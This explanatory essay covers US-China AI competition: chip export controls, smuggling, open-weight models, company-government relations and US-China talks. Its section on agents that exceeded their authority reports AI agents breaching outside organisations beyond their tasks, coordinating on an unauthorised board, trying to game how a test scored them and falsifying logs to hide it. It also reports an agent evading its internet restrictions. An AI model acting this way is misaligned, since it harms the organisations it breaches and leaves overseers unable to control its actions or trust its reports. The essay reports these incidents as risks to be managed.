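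The United States would come much closer to passing the independence test in a coalition with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, if China could not cut off Taiwan. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, warns that trying to disentangle the chip industry would hurt American companies and Taiwan. He also argues that China's dependence on the world economy gives China's leaders more to lose by invading Taiwan. Moving chip production to the United States would make the country more independent, but could also give it less reason to defend Taiwan.

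### Chip export controls and their effect

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It can restrict even chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American software, equipment or designs.

American officials disagree about what the controls are for. The Biden administration aimed to slow China down and keep it from reaching AGI first. Nvidia and David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The Trump administration has allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had pressed his staff to approve these sales faster.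 But in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

BIS has meanwhile tightened the rules for better chips, confirming on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply them to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been buying Blackwell chips this way for 18 months, although Trump officials disputed that there was a loophole.

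Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips and that linked data centres count as one. That is less than 1% of the clusters of 100,000 chips or more on which leading companies train models. Data centres that already serve these companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

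The rule does not ban large-scale renting outright, because BIS will consider applications case by case (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training one large model but useful for running finished ones.

American controls also constrain friendly countries. The rule adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also immediately disrupts some chip designers in Israel, because foreign factories now need a licence to transfer advanced chips designed by unapproved companies.

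American export controls seem to have reduced China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it must print fine circuits in several steps with older equipment, which is slower. China is also short of fast memory. Without the controls, it would almost certainly have more computing power. Yet its best models are only months behind American ones, partly because its developers use chips efficiently and learn from American models.

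Smuggling also weakens the controls. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries smuggled Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, that would be roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips, enough for a large cluster but not one of the biggest.

### Chinese open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model, it is even harder to contain than chips. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and American models for 15.8%. The three best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 were all Chinese.

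Downloads are a poor measure of influence because people may download a model and never use it. But open models reduce the power the United States could get from its closed ones. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute, but a government that has already downloaded a good Chinese model can keep using it if it has enough chips. China can't withdraw the model either, so publishing it gives China less control over users than a closed service would.

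### Companies and the government

Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic with the East India companies, which negotiated with kings and had their own armies. But the AI companies have no armies, and they need government permission to export chips. The Trump administration also expects them to give defence and intelligence agencies privileged access to their models.

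Anthropic and the Pentagon came into conflict over such access in late 2025 and early 2026, disagreeing about the use of Anthropic's Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which seriously threatened its business with the government. American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran at the time. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

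The dispute gives mixed evidence on the command test. A company could object to certain military uses, but the government could punish it and look for another supplier. In a war the government could probably go further, since the Defense Production Act lets a president direct private production for national defence. The government's greater weakness is that it depends on the companies' engineers to build, maintain and understand the systems.

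The companies also decide who gets their most dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The restriction keeps these abilities away from criminals, but it also lets a company choose which governments and organisations can use them to find weaknesses in their own networks.

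### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed at finding out how the test scored them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done.

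Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September, during training, an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents by pausing some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably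 stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In these incidents, which mostly happened in tests that encouraged hacking, the agents pursued their task by unauthorised means rather than refusing orders. That would still be dangerous in a military system. An agent with orders to watch a Chinese network might attack it, and China would have no way of knowing that the American government had not intended this. Newer models are not clearly safer. In simulations by AISI with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

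A two-week pause would use up about a tenth of a four-to-six-month lead, so the United States could take several short pauses and stay ahead, but a year's delay would erase the lead unless China slowed down too. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. The plan makes sense if the lead is long enough, and chip controls are one way to lengthen it.

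If a government gained full command of such systems, its own citizens might find it harder to restrain. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help that leader seize power. A state that got most of its income from AI would also depend less on taxpayers. Full command of AI could therefore weaken the voters and Congress who have limited American wars. Systems that obeyed the law rather than an individual would reduce this danger, but someone would still have to check that they obeyed it.

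### Two AI empires

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt believe that AI is creating two empires, one American and one Chinese. They define an empire as a state with authority over distant populations that have not clearly consented to it. For several decades, developers could copy software almost for free, so scarce resources mattered little. But frontier AI needs scarce chips, minerals, energy and capital, and only a few companies in the two countries have enough of them. Other countries supply minerals and cheap labour, including Kenyan workers who label data for a few dollars an hour. These countries buy access to the models, and Huxiu notes that the supplier could change the price or withdraw access overnight. China built its empire under a 2017 plan, while the American one grew mostly out of private investment.

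The essay predicts that money will decide how long the American and Chinese AI empires last. The United States can use foreign savings to pay for data centres because the dollar is the main reserve currency, while China relies on its state banks. But American interest payments already exceed defence spending and would be twice as large by about 2036 on the present path. The essay suggests that an AI empire could decline if its rival overtakes it, it runs out of money, its innovation stalls, or its own people rebel. American communities may resist data centres, for example, while modifiable open models could weaken the Chinese government's control of information.

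The economist Andrew Watt objects to the argument about debt. He argues that debt need not be a crushing burden for a government that borrows in its own currency, and he distinguishes financial problems from shortages of real resources. He thinks China's strength in electricity gives it an advantage. He is right that debt alone would not stop the United States from building data centres, but high interest payments still make it politically harder to raise other spending.

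The word "empire" also exaggerates how much control a country gains by selling AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can stall the American AI industry, and colonies rarely had that kind of power over an empire. Open-weight models also give poorer countries some choice. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg make a better case for dependence by distinguishing access to AI tools from the ability to build, run and secure the underlying systems. Very few countries have that ability. Even so, if there were two AI empires, neither the United States nor China would dominate the other.

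### Talks between the United States and China

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The American and Chinese governments have since at least begun to discuss the risks. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

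Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions, but being "involved" could mean as little as approving a list of targets that an AI system has chosen.

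The incident channel could be more useful if the two countries agree on how to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. A quick warning that an agent had escaped could keep China from mistaking an accident for an American attack. But it would also reveal something about what American companies were building, so Washington might hesitate to send it. McGuire doubts the two countries can agree on much more for now, because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up.
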